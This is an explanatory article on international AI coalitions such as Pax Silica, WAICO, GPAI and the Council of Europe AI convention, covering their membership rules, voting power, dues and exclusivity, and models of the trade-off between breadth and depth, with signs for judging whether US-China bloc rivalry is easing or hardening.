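# Open and exclusive international AI coalitions and their effect on rivalry between blocs

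## What is an AI coalition, and what makes one open?

An AI coalition is a standing arrangement in which several governments act together on artificial intelligence. It may be based on a treaty or on a declaration with no legal force, and it may have a secretariat and a budget or only scheduled meetings. In the basic sense, a coalition is open if any state can join it on published terms, regardless of its political system or alliances.

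For several years governments mostly wrote principles for AI, but *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) describes a turn since then toward standing institutions, each with its own members and purpose. These institutions form what political scientists call a "regime complex", which Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as a collage of overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over the rest. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, took part in none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, an opinion article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, uses this figure to explain the demand for new bodies.

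### What governments pool

AI coalitions differ in what governments contribute to them. States share rules through the 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, also formed in 2024, links government bodies that work on the safety of advanced models. Pax Silica, the US-led coalition launched in December 2025, covers critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the China-led body that 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026, offers training, among other things. China's president, Xi Jinping, announced 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years.

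Computing power is harder to pool because data centres need land, electricity and a lot of money. When Paraguay joined Pax Silica in October 2026, it agreed with Washington to explore using Paraguayan hydropower and minerals for AI infrastructure. The Hans India's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* notes that the announcement did not name a data centre, a company or a sum.

Some of these goods are excludable benefits, which a coalition can give to members and withhold from everyone else. For example, in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, announced a "Pax Pass" that would give partners pre-approved, expedited customs processing for AI goods they ship through Panama, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). An open-weight model is not excludable, because anyone may download its trained parameters. States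 would not have to join WAICO to use Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The company planned to release the model's full weights eleven days after the WAICO signing, according to aicentral's *China Plants The Flag*.

A coalition's breadth is how many states belong and how varied they are, while its depth is how much members must do that they would not have done anyway. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which is about as broad as an agreement can get but is not binding. The European Union's AI Act covers only 27 states but backs its rules with fines. Depth is harder to judge from outside than breadth, because even a strictly worded promise adds nothing if the government already planned to keep it. Formal institutions are not a measure of depth either. Guey and colleagues gave each body a point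 for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, got four out of five despite being non-binding.

### Blocs and the states between them

A bloc is a group of states aligned with one leading power on security, trade and technology. Bloc rivalry is competition in which each bloc treats the other's gains as its own losses. Governments in rival blocs therefore care where a third country buys its chips, and they respond with trade controls, military preparation and coalitions of their own. Countries can also compete without this kind of rivalry, as when two of them try to build the best model but neither minds where a third buys its chips.

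A counter-coalition is a coalition founded in response to another, usually by states outside the first or unhappy with it. Sources disagree about what WAICO was responding to. Guey and colleagues read it as a response to older Western-led bodies that admit members by shared values, which at least fits the dates. JNS's *Does China's world AI coalition change the global order?*, a partisan Israeli-focused commentary, holds that Pax Silica probably triggered WAICO. But China's premier, Li Qiang, had announced WAICO in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed, so Pax Silica could not have prompted the idea, though it may have sped up the founding.

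The United States and China lead the two blocs because, between them, they hold much of what other countries need to use AI at scale. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion for the United States, $97 billion for China and $46 billion for France and Germany together. Those figures are almost two years old, so the exact ratios will have changed. China leads in materials. JNS puts its share at roughly 60% of the mining and about 90% of the refining of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, while the United States and its partners lead in the most advanced models and in chip design. China is trying to close the chip gap, and in July 2026 Huawei showed a cluster of 8,192 AI chips designed to run without US semiconductors. Few other states can supply themselves at every stage.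 Kazakhstan, for example, does not produce the core technology it wants, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Even members of the US-led group have ties to both sides. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the United Arab Emirates' work with China on Emirati AI capacity, and American worry about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology.

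Kazakhstan, India and the Emirates are third states, meaning that they lead neither bloc and can join one coalition, both or neither. Kazakhstan chose dual membership, joining both. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington about three weeks before the country signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai.

### Four entry gates

An entry gate is the test a state must pass to join. Guey and colleagues sorted fifteen AI instruments and institutions into four categories by their entry gates. The categories are useful, though the draft dates from June 2026, before WAICO had a treaty, and nobody has yet checked whether a second team would sort the cases the same way.

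- **Shared values.** A group of mostly advanced economies founded the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 around human rights and the democratic values its members had in common. A state qualifies by already holding those commitments.
- **Capability.** A state must bring something the others need. At its launch Pax Silica's stated aim was to unite the countries that host the world's most advanced technology companies, in the wording that NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* carried.
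- **Region.** Only African states can belong to the African Union, whose members share a continental AI strategy.
- **Open to any state.** WAICO's only membership requirement is sovereign statehood, according to Daily Sabah.

In practice, coalitions often combine different kinds of gates. Pax Silica has since admitted Kazakhstan and Paraguay, which host no leading chip or AI companies but do have minerals and, in Paraguay's case, hydropower, so "capability" now includes raw inputs. Admission is also partly political. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) refers to coordination among "trusted allies and partners", and existing members judge for themselves whom to trust. The OECD principles are also hard to classify. Guey and colleagues code them as capability-gated, but elsewhere in the same paper group them with the bodies that tie AI to human rights and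 democracy.

Their table also has a fifth label, "club", for groups that states join by invitation, such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley in Britain. Such a group need not be politically uniform, since the British government invited China, but an uninvited state has no published standard it could meet to get in.

### Four meanings of "open"

Whether an AI coalition is open depends on four things: who may join, which members have a say, who gets the benefits, and whether members may also belong to a rival coalition. Most arguments about openness concern who may join, but a coalition can be open in one of these respects and closed in another.

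The Bletchley summit was open only to invited governments, but it produced a benefit available to everyone. The 28 governments that took part agreed to commission an expert report on the state of AI science. Anyone can read the resulting International AI Safety Report, including officials of states that were not invited.

Paraguay became Pax Silica's 26th signatory, but signing brought it only a framework for later talks, with no confirmed project or funding. Counting a coalition's signatories is therefore a poor way to judge who benefits from it.

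Membership in a coalition does not guarantee a say in its decisions. Pax Silica grew from seven signatories at its launch to 26 in October 2026, which suggests it is becoming more open. In November, though, only ten participants signed its San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The ten resolved to set up working groups "among us" and proposed five subjects, including supply chains and security. Unless the other participants sign later or are invited, this smaller group will do the detailed work. WAICO is more open to new members and had 38 by August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. It is less clear how much say those members have. In June, Guey and colleagues found that who pays and who decides were both undefined, and after the signing Daily Sabah still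 found no budget mechanism. Open membership is compatible with one government making most of the decisions and also with real equality among members, and voting rules and budget shares would help show which is the case.

The last meaning concerns exclusivity conditions, which are rules or threats meant to keep members out of rival coalitions. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 governments that had signed a related American statement on AI. The draft warned that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with joining initiatives whose demands conflicted with it. It did not name China, but according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα διεκδικούν συμμάχους στην κούρσα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), in the Greek trade publication InfoCom, an American official told Reuters the point was that countries "cannot have it both ways". IntelliNews' *Washington may force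 Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* quotes a line from the draft, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." At the time of those reports, officials had not sent the letter and could still change it, so the condition was only a possible one. If Washington adopted it, Pax Silica could keep admitting new states while becoming more closed to any country that wants technology from both the United States and China.

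### How to tell whether rivalry has eased or hardened

Leaders' statements are a poor guide here because both governments say they want stable relations in the same weeks that they restrict each other's trade. Five signs are easier to check against public records.

| Sign | Rivalry has eased if | Rivalry has hardened if |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Governments lift controls or license more kinds of goods | They add goods, firms or places to their control lists |
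| Dual membership | More third states join both coalitions and stay | States quit one, or stay out, after a warning |
| Voting splits | Each bloc votes for the other's texts and candidates | The blocs vote against each other |
| Military incidents | Dangerous encounters become rarer, and the two sides explain them quickly | Encounters become more frequent, or explanations stop |
| Working contacts | Officials meet on schedule and use the channels they set up | They cancel meetings and leave calls unanswered |

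Export controls are the easiest measure of rivalry to put a date on. In June 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of "Chinese military companies" to 188 entities, and two weeks later China added ten American entities to its own control list. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The rules are a better measure than trade, because low sales can mean either hostility or just a preference for domestic suppliers. Nvidia's H200 chip remained available to China under licence, for example, but orders were few. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

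Dual membership has a similar problem. In October 2026 Kazakhstan was the only Pax Silica signatory that also belonged to WAICO. This small overlap does not prove a hard division, because states may sort themselves without any pressure. Guey and colleagues expected little overlap between WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI for this reason, even without formal exclusion. How governments respond to a warning is stronger evidence. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan (a WAICO signatory that also wants more cooperation with Washington) both pushed back against the American draft, according to IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

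Kerry and colleagues note that the United States and China each supported the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI, while their direct cooperation stayed tentative and narrow. A government gives up little by supporting a non-binding text. Elections for posts reveal more about rivalry, because somebody has to lose. Contests to lead the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, had already become more contentious by 2024.

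Military incidents traditionally mean near-collisions between ships or aircraft, but AI makes it less clear what counts as one. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who argued that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack if software agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Any count of incidents therefore depends on the two governments sharing a definition, and it was not clear before their November talks that they did.

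Working contacts between the United States and China grew during 2026. In September the two presidents agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, though the channel will be stronger evidence of cooperation once the two governments have used it in a crisis. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) both report the dialogue, and the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". A new trade board met for the first time in November, before the leaders' third meeting of the year, which The Straits Times describes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After the leaders met, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

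The signs can point in opposite directions within days. The trade board met on 13 November, the new chip limits came on the 16th, and the presidents met on the 19th. Following each sign separately over months makes more sense than adding them into one score. Crediting a change to a coalition requires further evidence. The November meetings were bilateral and ran through neither Pax Silica nor WAICO, so an improvement in relations after them would, on its own, be little evidence of what either coalition has done.

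## Which rules decide who can join and what members get?

Founders set most of the rules on membership and benefits in a coalition's founding text, before any other state applies. They face these choices in roughly this order: purpose and scope, signature and accession, who approves an applicant, conditions of entry, voting, dues, headquarters and staff, benefits, observers and partial membership, exclusivity, and suspension and exit. A strict choice on a later item can cancel a generous choice on an earlier one.

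Two AI bodies have published terms detailed enough to compare. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI convention, a binding treaty, for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a policy forum with no treaty of its own. It merged with the OECD's work on AI in July 2024, and the OECD supplies its secretariat.

### Purpose and scope

Drafters first decide whether the coalition will deal with civil AI, military AI or both. A civil-only coalition is easier to join because a government can sign without exposing its armed forces to outside scrutiny. Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Parties also need not apply the treaty to work that protects their national security, provided that the work respects international law and democratic institutions.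 The article also excludes most research on systems that developers have not yet released. Each party must formally declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

Each of these exemptions removes a reason for states to stay out of the convention, but also reduces what it requires of its members. Even if every state ratified it, the convention would not cover military AI.

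Drafters can also attract members by widening the range of issues an agreement covers. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) gives the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. An AI coalition could similarly offer computing power or model access in return for safety commitments.

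### Signature and accession

Some treaties are open for any state to sign, but only a named group can sign the Council of Europe's AI convention without an invitation. Under Article 30, that group consists of the organisation's members, the European Union, and non-member states that took part in the drafting. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that there are 46 member states and 11 such non-members, including the United States and the Vatican. With the EU, that makes 58 possible signatories.

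Every other state comes under Article 31, which sets out a longer route.

1. The convention must enter into force, which takes five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.
2. The existing parties must all consent to inviting the new state.
3. The Committee of Ministers, where the foreign ministers of the 46 member states sit, must approve the invitation by the majority that the organisation's statute prescribes.
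4. Within that committee, the representatives of states that are parties must vote for the invitation unanimously.
5. The invited state deposits its instrument of accession and becomes a party a little over three months later.

The second and fourth steps are similar but cover different governments. The consent of all parties includes those with no seat on the Committee of Ministers, such as the EU or, if it ever ratified, the United States. The committee's own majority vote gives a say to European governments that have not ratified the treaty. Any single party can block an applicant, so the convention becomes formally harder to join with each new party.

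In September 2026, states that had not helped draft the convention could not yet be invited to join it. The EU was then the only signatory to have deposited its ratification, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified. Their signatures still carry some legal weight, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires signatories to refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose. Portfolio reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this condition "expressive hard law", meaning a text that is binding in form but works mostly as a signal for now.

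When the Council of Europe adopted the treaty, it described it as "also open to non-European countries". That is accurate for the 11 non-European countries that took part in the drafting. Whether others can join depends on other governments, and the preamble indicates what those governments would look for, since it refers to extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values". Access therefore depended mainly on being invited to the negotiations. WAICO, by comparison, requires only that a new member be a sovereign state.

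### Approval and conditions of entry

GPAI's requirement that members share certain values goes back to its fifteen founders, who invoked "our shared democratic values" in the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Before the merger, an applicant sent a letter of intent signed at ministerial level and endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and GPAI's Steering Committee then assessed the application.

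The current written terms are stricter, and they are public. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists three conditions that a country must "meet and sustain": adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI, show that it is proactive in advancing responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts in the subject.

| | Council of Europe AI convention | GPAI since the merger |
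|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | The Committee of Ministers, by inviting a state | The applicant, by writing to the secretariat |
| When | Only after the treaty enters into force | At any time |
| Test | No listed criteria in the accession article; the preamble refers to shared values | Three published conditions |
| Who must agree | Every party, plus a majority of the Committee of Ministers | All existing members, by consensus |
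| Final step | Deposit of an instrument of accession | Exchange of letters with the OECD |

GPAI is easier to approach, and an applicant may attend meetings while members consider its case. But a country that meets all three conditions still has no right to join, because any member can withhold its agreement. GPAI's (2024) concept note for the merged partnership describes membership as "fully open to other countries by consensus", but requiring consensus conflicts with being fully open. GPAI fails the basic definition of openness both because it tests applicants' values and because its members have a veto.

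How members use that discretion matters more than the wording. At the merger, the OECD (2024) hoped to welcome developing and emerging economies, and Science|Business (2024) quoted the partners as seeking new members "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". An earlier version of the OECD's membership page listed 44 countries. The current one lists 46 and the EU, and the two additions are Malta and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is poor. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy, so its admission also suggests that members do not think the human rights condition requires democracy. The lists do not show which governments applied and failed, or never applied, so they can't show how open membership is.

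Instead of requiring a unanimous vote, founders can let states join by signature alone, have a secretariat check applicants against fixed criteria, or require a simple majority. Each of these makes it harder for one hostile member to keep a qualified state out, but they are uncommon. The political scientist Christina Davis, in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), gathered the membership provisions of more than 300 international organisations and found that they commonly select members the way a social club does. In a later summary, *Who Joins the Club*, Davis (2025) writes that founders often leave accession rules vague on purpose, that a typical organisation requires a unanimous or supermajority vote, and that few run standardised reviews of whether an applicant complies.

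Vague membership rules let existing members choose applicants on political grounds. Across more than 200 multilateral economic organisations, Davis found that a state was significantly more likely to belong if it was geopolitically aligned with the existing members, measured by alliances or similar voting at the UN. Trade ties also mattered. For example, any government that controls its own trade policy is eligible to join the global trade regime, yet Davis notes that Japan and South Korea were helped to join as Cold War allies, while the Soviet Union and China stayed outside for over fifty years. These are economic bodies, and AI coalitions are too new for a similar test. But a published list of conditions is weak evidence of openness if members can still vote against an applicant that meets them.

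Leading states do not always want to exclude their rivals. *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, political scientist Allison Carnegie's review of Davis's book, points to a tension between excluding rivals for security reasons and admitting them.

### Voting

Voting rules range from strict equality to heavy weighting. Each member of the UN General Assembly has one vote. In the Security Council, the five permanent members can also veto resolutions. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank give more votes to the larger economies, which provide the capital. The satellite organisation Intelsat also weighted its votes. GPAI's Plenary, which approves its budget and new members, decides by consensus.

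A coalition's voting rules can determine whether its founder is able to block decisions. Suppose a coalition has 31 members, the founder holds 40% of the weighted votes, the other 30 hold 2% each, and a decision needs 65%. The other 30 hold only 60% together, so they cannot act without the founder. The founder needs just 13 of them to reach 66%. If each member instead had one vote and decisions required two-thirds, 21 members could pass a decision without the founder.

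| | Weighted votes, 65% threshold | One vote per state, two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Can the other 30 act without the founder? | No | Yes, if 21 agree |
| How many others does the founder need to pass a decision? | 13 | 20 |
| Can the founder block a decision alone? | Yes | No |
| How many of the other 30 must object to block a decision the founder supports? | 18 | 11 |

A member has a veto if its share of the votes is larger than 100% minus the threshold. Here the threshold is 65%, so any share above 35% is enough, and the founder has 40%. If the threshold fell to 60%, the founder's 40% would no longer give it a veto.

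Vote shares also understate the founder's influence. Game theorists measure voting power with the Shapley value, which here is the probability that a member's votes carry the total past 65% when members declare support for a proposal one at a time, in random order. The founder's votes do this whenever at least 13 others have declared before it, which is true of 18 of the 31 places in the order. Its power is therefore 18/31, or about 58%, compared with 1.4% for each of the others. If each state had one vote, every member's power would be 1/31, or 3.2%.

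Adding members makes it easier to outvote the founder only if the founding text lets the founder's share of the votes fall. If each new member adds two votes and the founder stays at 40, the others can outvote the founder once there are 38 of them, with 76 of the 116 votes, or 65.5%. But if the text fixes the founder's share at 40% of the total, the others will have 60% whether there are 30 of them or 150.

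The weighted coalition could publish its terms and admit any state, and the founder would still decide what it does. GPAI, by contrast, is selective about admission, but its rules promise members an "equal footing", so Senegal can formally block a decision as easily as the United States can. Consensus protects small states well against decisions they dislike, but it gives them less help in getting anything done, because every other member can also refuse.

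### Dues, seat and staff

High dues keep poor states out, while unequal contributions give the biggest payers a claim to more influence. The merger plan cut GPAI's annual fee from €54,000 to €20,000 for members that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget. That is a minor expense for most governments, and the requirement to nominate qualified experts may be harder to meet.

The organisation that hosts a coalition's secretariat can limit what some members get to vote on. In 2023, members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) failed to agree on a new deal for hosting their secretariat at the OECD. A working group proposed either keeping the partnership's structure and moving the secretariat elsewhere, or merging with the OECD's work on AI, and the members chose to merge. The partnership now runs under the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations. Of its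 46 member countries, 38 belong to the OECD, and the other eight, including Brazil, India and Senegal, do not. All 46 approve the partnership's budget on equal terms, but according to the concept note, this budget is ultimately part of the OECD's overall budget, which the eight have no vote on. If each of the eight pays the standard fee, together they contribute €160,000 a year, so the secretariat depends mostly on money from OECD countries.

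Staffing rules can narrow or widen this gap. Under the concept note, nationals of every member would become eligible for secretariat jobs, with selection on merit. Founders could go further and reserve posts by region, so that some of the officials who draft the documents come from poorer members.

The Council of Europe's convention ties outsiders to a host organisation in a similar way. The organisation's secretariat serves the Conference of the Parties, where parties discuss how to apply and interpret the treaty. A party that is not a member of the organisation must help fund the conference, and it agrees the amount with the Committee of Ministers. It has no seat on that committee, yet the committee must approve any amendment to the treaty before it goes to the parties. Every party must then accept the amendment, so a non-member can block a change it opposes.

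### Benefits, observers and partial membership

Founders can keep a coalition's benefits for members or share them with everyone. Koremenos and colleagues argue that states have a reason to accept the conditions of membership if outsiders get nothing. A military alliance, for example, can protect only its members, whereas countries that cut ozone-depleting gases cannot stop others from benefiting from the repaired ozone layer. An AI coalition that offers chips or funds can therefore demand more of applicants than one that mainly produces principles.

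Neither of the two AI bodies has much to withhold from non-members. Article 25 of the convention encourages parties to help non-parties act consistently with it and, where appropriate, to include them in exchanges of information about AI risks. GPAI publishes the reports that its Plenary approves and declassifies, but only its members can choose which subjects the reports cover.

Observer status lets a coalition consult more states and outside groups without sharing control of decisions. Businesses, trade unions, civil society groups and technical experts join GPAI's Plenary as observers, and they can contribute to the discussion but not to the decision. The Plenary may also admit non-member countries and intergovernmental organisations as observers by consensus, and the ministerial Council can invite particular countries to discuss a single theme. These arrangements let a government that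 is unsure about full membership, or that expects a veto, hear what the members are planning.

Partial membership can also include a role in preparing decisions. GPAI's Steering Group meets about once a month and drafts agendas, work programmes and membership proposals for the Plenary. It has seats for interested governments, stakeholder groups and research centres in France, Canada and Japan. The group takes no decisions, but the states that attend will shape what the other members vote on.

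### Rival memberships

Founders can allow members to join any other coalition, allow it only if the commitments are compatible, or forbid it. Article 27 of the convention takes the second approach. Parties that have another agreement with each other on the same matters may keep applying it, provided that they respect the convention's object and purpose. EU members apply EU rules among themselves on similar terms. The convention does not stop a party from joining another AI body, and none of GPAI's three conditions concerns other memberships.

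A compatibility clause applies to what a state does under its other commitments. The American draft letter on Pax Silica went further by treating joining a conflicting initiative as a problem in itself. This difference matters most to third states, because they can usually adjust how they carry out two agreements but cannot join one only in part.

### Suspension and exit

Entry rules assess a state when it applies, so founders also have to decide what happens if it later changes. Under Article 23 of the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Conference of the Parties may restrict a state's participation in its work if the Council has expelled that state for seriously violating its commitments to human rights and the rule of law. It can do the same to a party outside the Council if the Committee of Ministers has broken off relations on similar grounds. In both cases, the state's obligations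 under the treaty continue.

GPAI's terms require members to keep meeting the conditions of entry but set no penalty for a member that stops. Because GPAI makes decisions by consensus, such a member could presumably block action against itself unless the others agreed on a different procedure.

A party may withdraw from the convention at any time by giving notice, and its withdrawal takes effect a little over three months later. An exit clause like this can broaden a coalition, because joining is less risky for a state that knows it can leave. It also weakens any promise that a government might want to abandon in a crisis. Parties cannot opt out of individual articles, except through one reservation available to federal states.

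Governments seldom use these clauses. Davis found that exit and expulsion are both rare, even when members regret admitting a state. If admission is close to permanent, founders have good reason to be cautious about whom they admit, and a workable suspension clause might let them be a little less cautious.

### When founders restrict entry and keep control

Koremenos and colleagues assume that states design institutions deliberately to solve particular problems of cooperation. From this they derive sixteen propositions, three about membership and three about control.

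Founders should restrict membership when members have strong incentives to cheat. Free riding gets worse in larger groups, and if two states can punish a cheating third only by suspending cooperation with each other, it may be better to leave the third out. Founders should also restrict membership when they are unsure what other governments want. A demanding entry test then helps reveal a state's intentions, because a state that plans to break the rules will not think membership worth the effort, whereas joining reveals nothing if it takes no effort. The World Trade Organization makes applicants change their domestic economic rules first, and NATO requires political and military reforms.

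Under the third membership proposition, by contrast, founders should admit more states when states disagree over how to divide the gains. Two rivals that compare themselves only with each other will treat any gain for one as a loss for the other. In a larger group, that comparison matters less and more bargains are possible, because a state that does badly against one partner can do well against another. This proposition bears most directly on bloc rivalry, but it conflicts with the advice on cheating, and many AI problems involve both cheating and disputes over gains. Koremenos and colleagues accept that membership rules cannot solve both problems at once, and suggest that founders facing both use a second tool, such as widening the range of issues covered.

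They expect each member to have less control as membership grows, because a large group in which everyone has a veto cannot act. They cite the EU, which moved toward majority voting as it expanded. They also expect states that contribute more to have more control, as in the Security Council and the IMF. When the future is hard to predict, they expect states to keep more power to block decisions, since a veto protects them if circumstances change unexpectedly.

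Eight case studies in the same journal issue, on subjects from prisoners of war to aviation, tested parts of this scheme. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) collected the results.

| Proposition | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger incentives to cheat lead to restricted membership | 3 | All against |
| Uncertainty about what others want leads to restricted membership | 2 | Both in favour |
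| Disputes over dividing gains lead to wider membership | 3 | Two in favour, one in favour with qualifications |
| More members means less control for each | 1 | Against |
| Unequal contributions lead to unequal control | 1 | Weakly in favour |
| An uncertain future leads to more individual control | 2 | Both in favour |

The first proposition failed, which surprised the researchers who proposed it. One case study dealt with pollution that crosses borders. If German factories poison a river and the Dutch suffer downstream, an agreement that leaves out Germany achieves nothing. An agreement to restrain dangerous AI would have the same defect if it left out the countries able to build it. The researchers also observed that organisations rarely expel anyone, so exclusion cannot do much to deter cheats.

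The evidence on control is thinner. Aviation contradicted the expectation that governments give up individual control in larger groups. They kept it because they saw air transport as a matter of security and national prestige. Many governments now see AI in the same way, which is a reason to doubt that size alone will lead an AI coalition to give up vetoes. The European Payments Union of 1950 gave weak support for unequal control. The United States supplied the hard currency and obtained majority voting on the managing board, but each European government could veto the board's decisions in a parent organisation.

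Twelve tests are few, and the contributors chose which propositions their cases could address. *(Re)discovering the continent* (Koremenos, 2016) describes a much larger later study, which used a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. One set of coders recorded the problems that each agreement faced and a separate set recorded its design, so that neither could fit its answers to the other's. The sample includes only agreements that entered into force, so it omits designs that states rejected.

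Where members were unequal in power, the powerful states often got special treatment through one-sided monitoring and punishment, but weighted voting was uncommon. An AI coalition could give every member one vote and still let its leading state inspect the others' data centres without opening its own to inspection.

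## What does a coalition gain and lose by admitting more states?

A new member can bring money, information or restraint that the others want. It can also use up shared resources and pull the common rules toward what it will accept. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on what the members share and whether they must all follow the same rules.

### Buchanan's theory of clubs

The economist James Buchanan analyzed a simple version of this problem in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). Some goods are private, like a loaf of bread that one household eats. Others are fully public, so any number of people can use them without leaving less for the rest. Buchanan studied the goods in between, which are best shared by more than one household but not by an unlimited number. Essential Scholars (2023), a series of introductions to economic thinkers, illustrates this with a swimming pool. Adding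 members lowers each member's bill but makes the pool more crowded. A bigger pool holds more people but costs more to build, so a club has to choose its membership and pool size together.

A computing cluster shared by several governments would work in much the same way. Suppose the cluster costs 100 a year, split equally among the members, and each member lengthens the queue enough to cost every member 1 a year. With n members, each bears a cost of 100/n + n, which is 25 with five members, 20 with ten and 25 again with twenty, so ten is best. If the members buy a cluster twice as large for 200, and each member then adds only half as much to queuing costs, the best number rises to twenty.

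An extra reader of a published report on AI risks takes nothing away from the others. Buchanan's theory therefore gives a coalition a reason to limit who shares its chips, but not who reads its safety research. The theory does not cover disagreement over how strict the coalition's rules should be, which is the subject of most of the later debate about breadth and depth.

### Starting with the committed states

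The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that large organisations tend to end up deeper if they start small. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants the least pollution and state 11 the most. The members choose a single limit by majority vote, so the limit that the middle member prefers wins. If all eleven states join at the start, the middle member is state 6. If only states 1 to 5 join, it is state 3, which wants a much stricter limit. The founders then admit others as they become willing to accept strict rules.

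A supermajority rule can protect the limit once the coalition grows. Downs and colleagues assumed that decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If the other six states joined later, their 55% of the votes would be too few to loosen the limit without help from the founders.

The drawback is that the other six states are under no limit until they join. The strategy works only if the coalition grows, and *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* gives some theoretical reason to expect growth. In its model, a coalition can start small and become large, and narrow, deep agreements last longer than broad, shallow ones. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the number of states matters most in a group's first agreement, when a large group wants very different things. They expect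 no trade-off between breadth and depth in follow-up agreements. Most AI coalitions are still negotiating their first commitments, so a large membership should weaken their terms most at this stage.

### Five states and a disclosure rule

Suppose five states are negotiating over how much their AI developers must disclose about dangerous capabilities. On a scale from 0 to 10, the most each would accept is 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2. If one rule applies to every member and each must consent to it, the least willing member sets the level. States outside the agreement disclose nothing.

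| Members | Level for each | Total disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The two most willing | 8 | 16 |
| The three most willing | 7 | 21 |
| The four most willing | 4 | 16 |
| All five, one common level | 2 | 10 |
| All five, separate levels | 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2 | 30 |

The third state is worth admitting because it contributes 7 and lowers the other two by only 1 each. The fourth contributes 4 but lowers the other three from 7 to 4 each, for a net loss of 5. The best coalition with a common level therefore has three members.

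Majority voting would not solve the problem. The middle state of the five would choose 7, but the two least willing states could refuse to sign. Gilligan points out that this is how treaties differ from laws, which bind a district even if its representatives voted against them.

Gilligan argues that the conflict between admitting more states and asking more of each comes from assuming that all members must adopt identical policies, which many treaties do not require. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different emission levels for different countries. With separate commitments the trade-off disappears, because each new member adds to the total and no other member has to do less.

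Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, describe the choice between a single agreement and tailored ones as a choice between two kinds of waste. A single agreement offers every state the same terms, however burdensome compliance is for that state, while tailored agreements multiply the negotiating work. Two tiers would be a reasonable compromise in the disclosure example. If the three most willing states accept 7 and the other two accept 2, the total is 25, which is most of the possible gain and requires negotiating only two sets of terms.

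Sometimes members need identical rules. Countries that share a currency have a single money supply, and the European Union set strict conditions for joining the euro. Members would also need a common format for reporting AI incidents, because governments could not easily combine reports in incompatible formats. A coalition that mainly sets such standards has more reason to be selective than one that collects national pledges.

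### When a reluctant member makes the others do more

Gilligan also built a bargaining model in which admitting a reluctant state leads other members to cooperate more. Each state has a preferred level of pollution for itself and wants everyone else's to be zero. One state proposes a treaty that names the members and sets a limit for each. Every invited state must accept, or the bargaining starts again. Once the treaty is in force, members punish cheating by temporarily returning to their old pollution levels.

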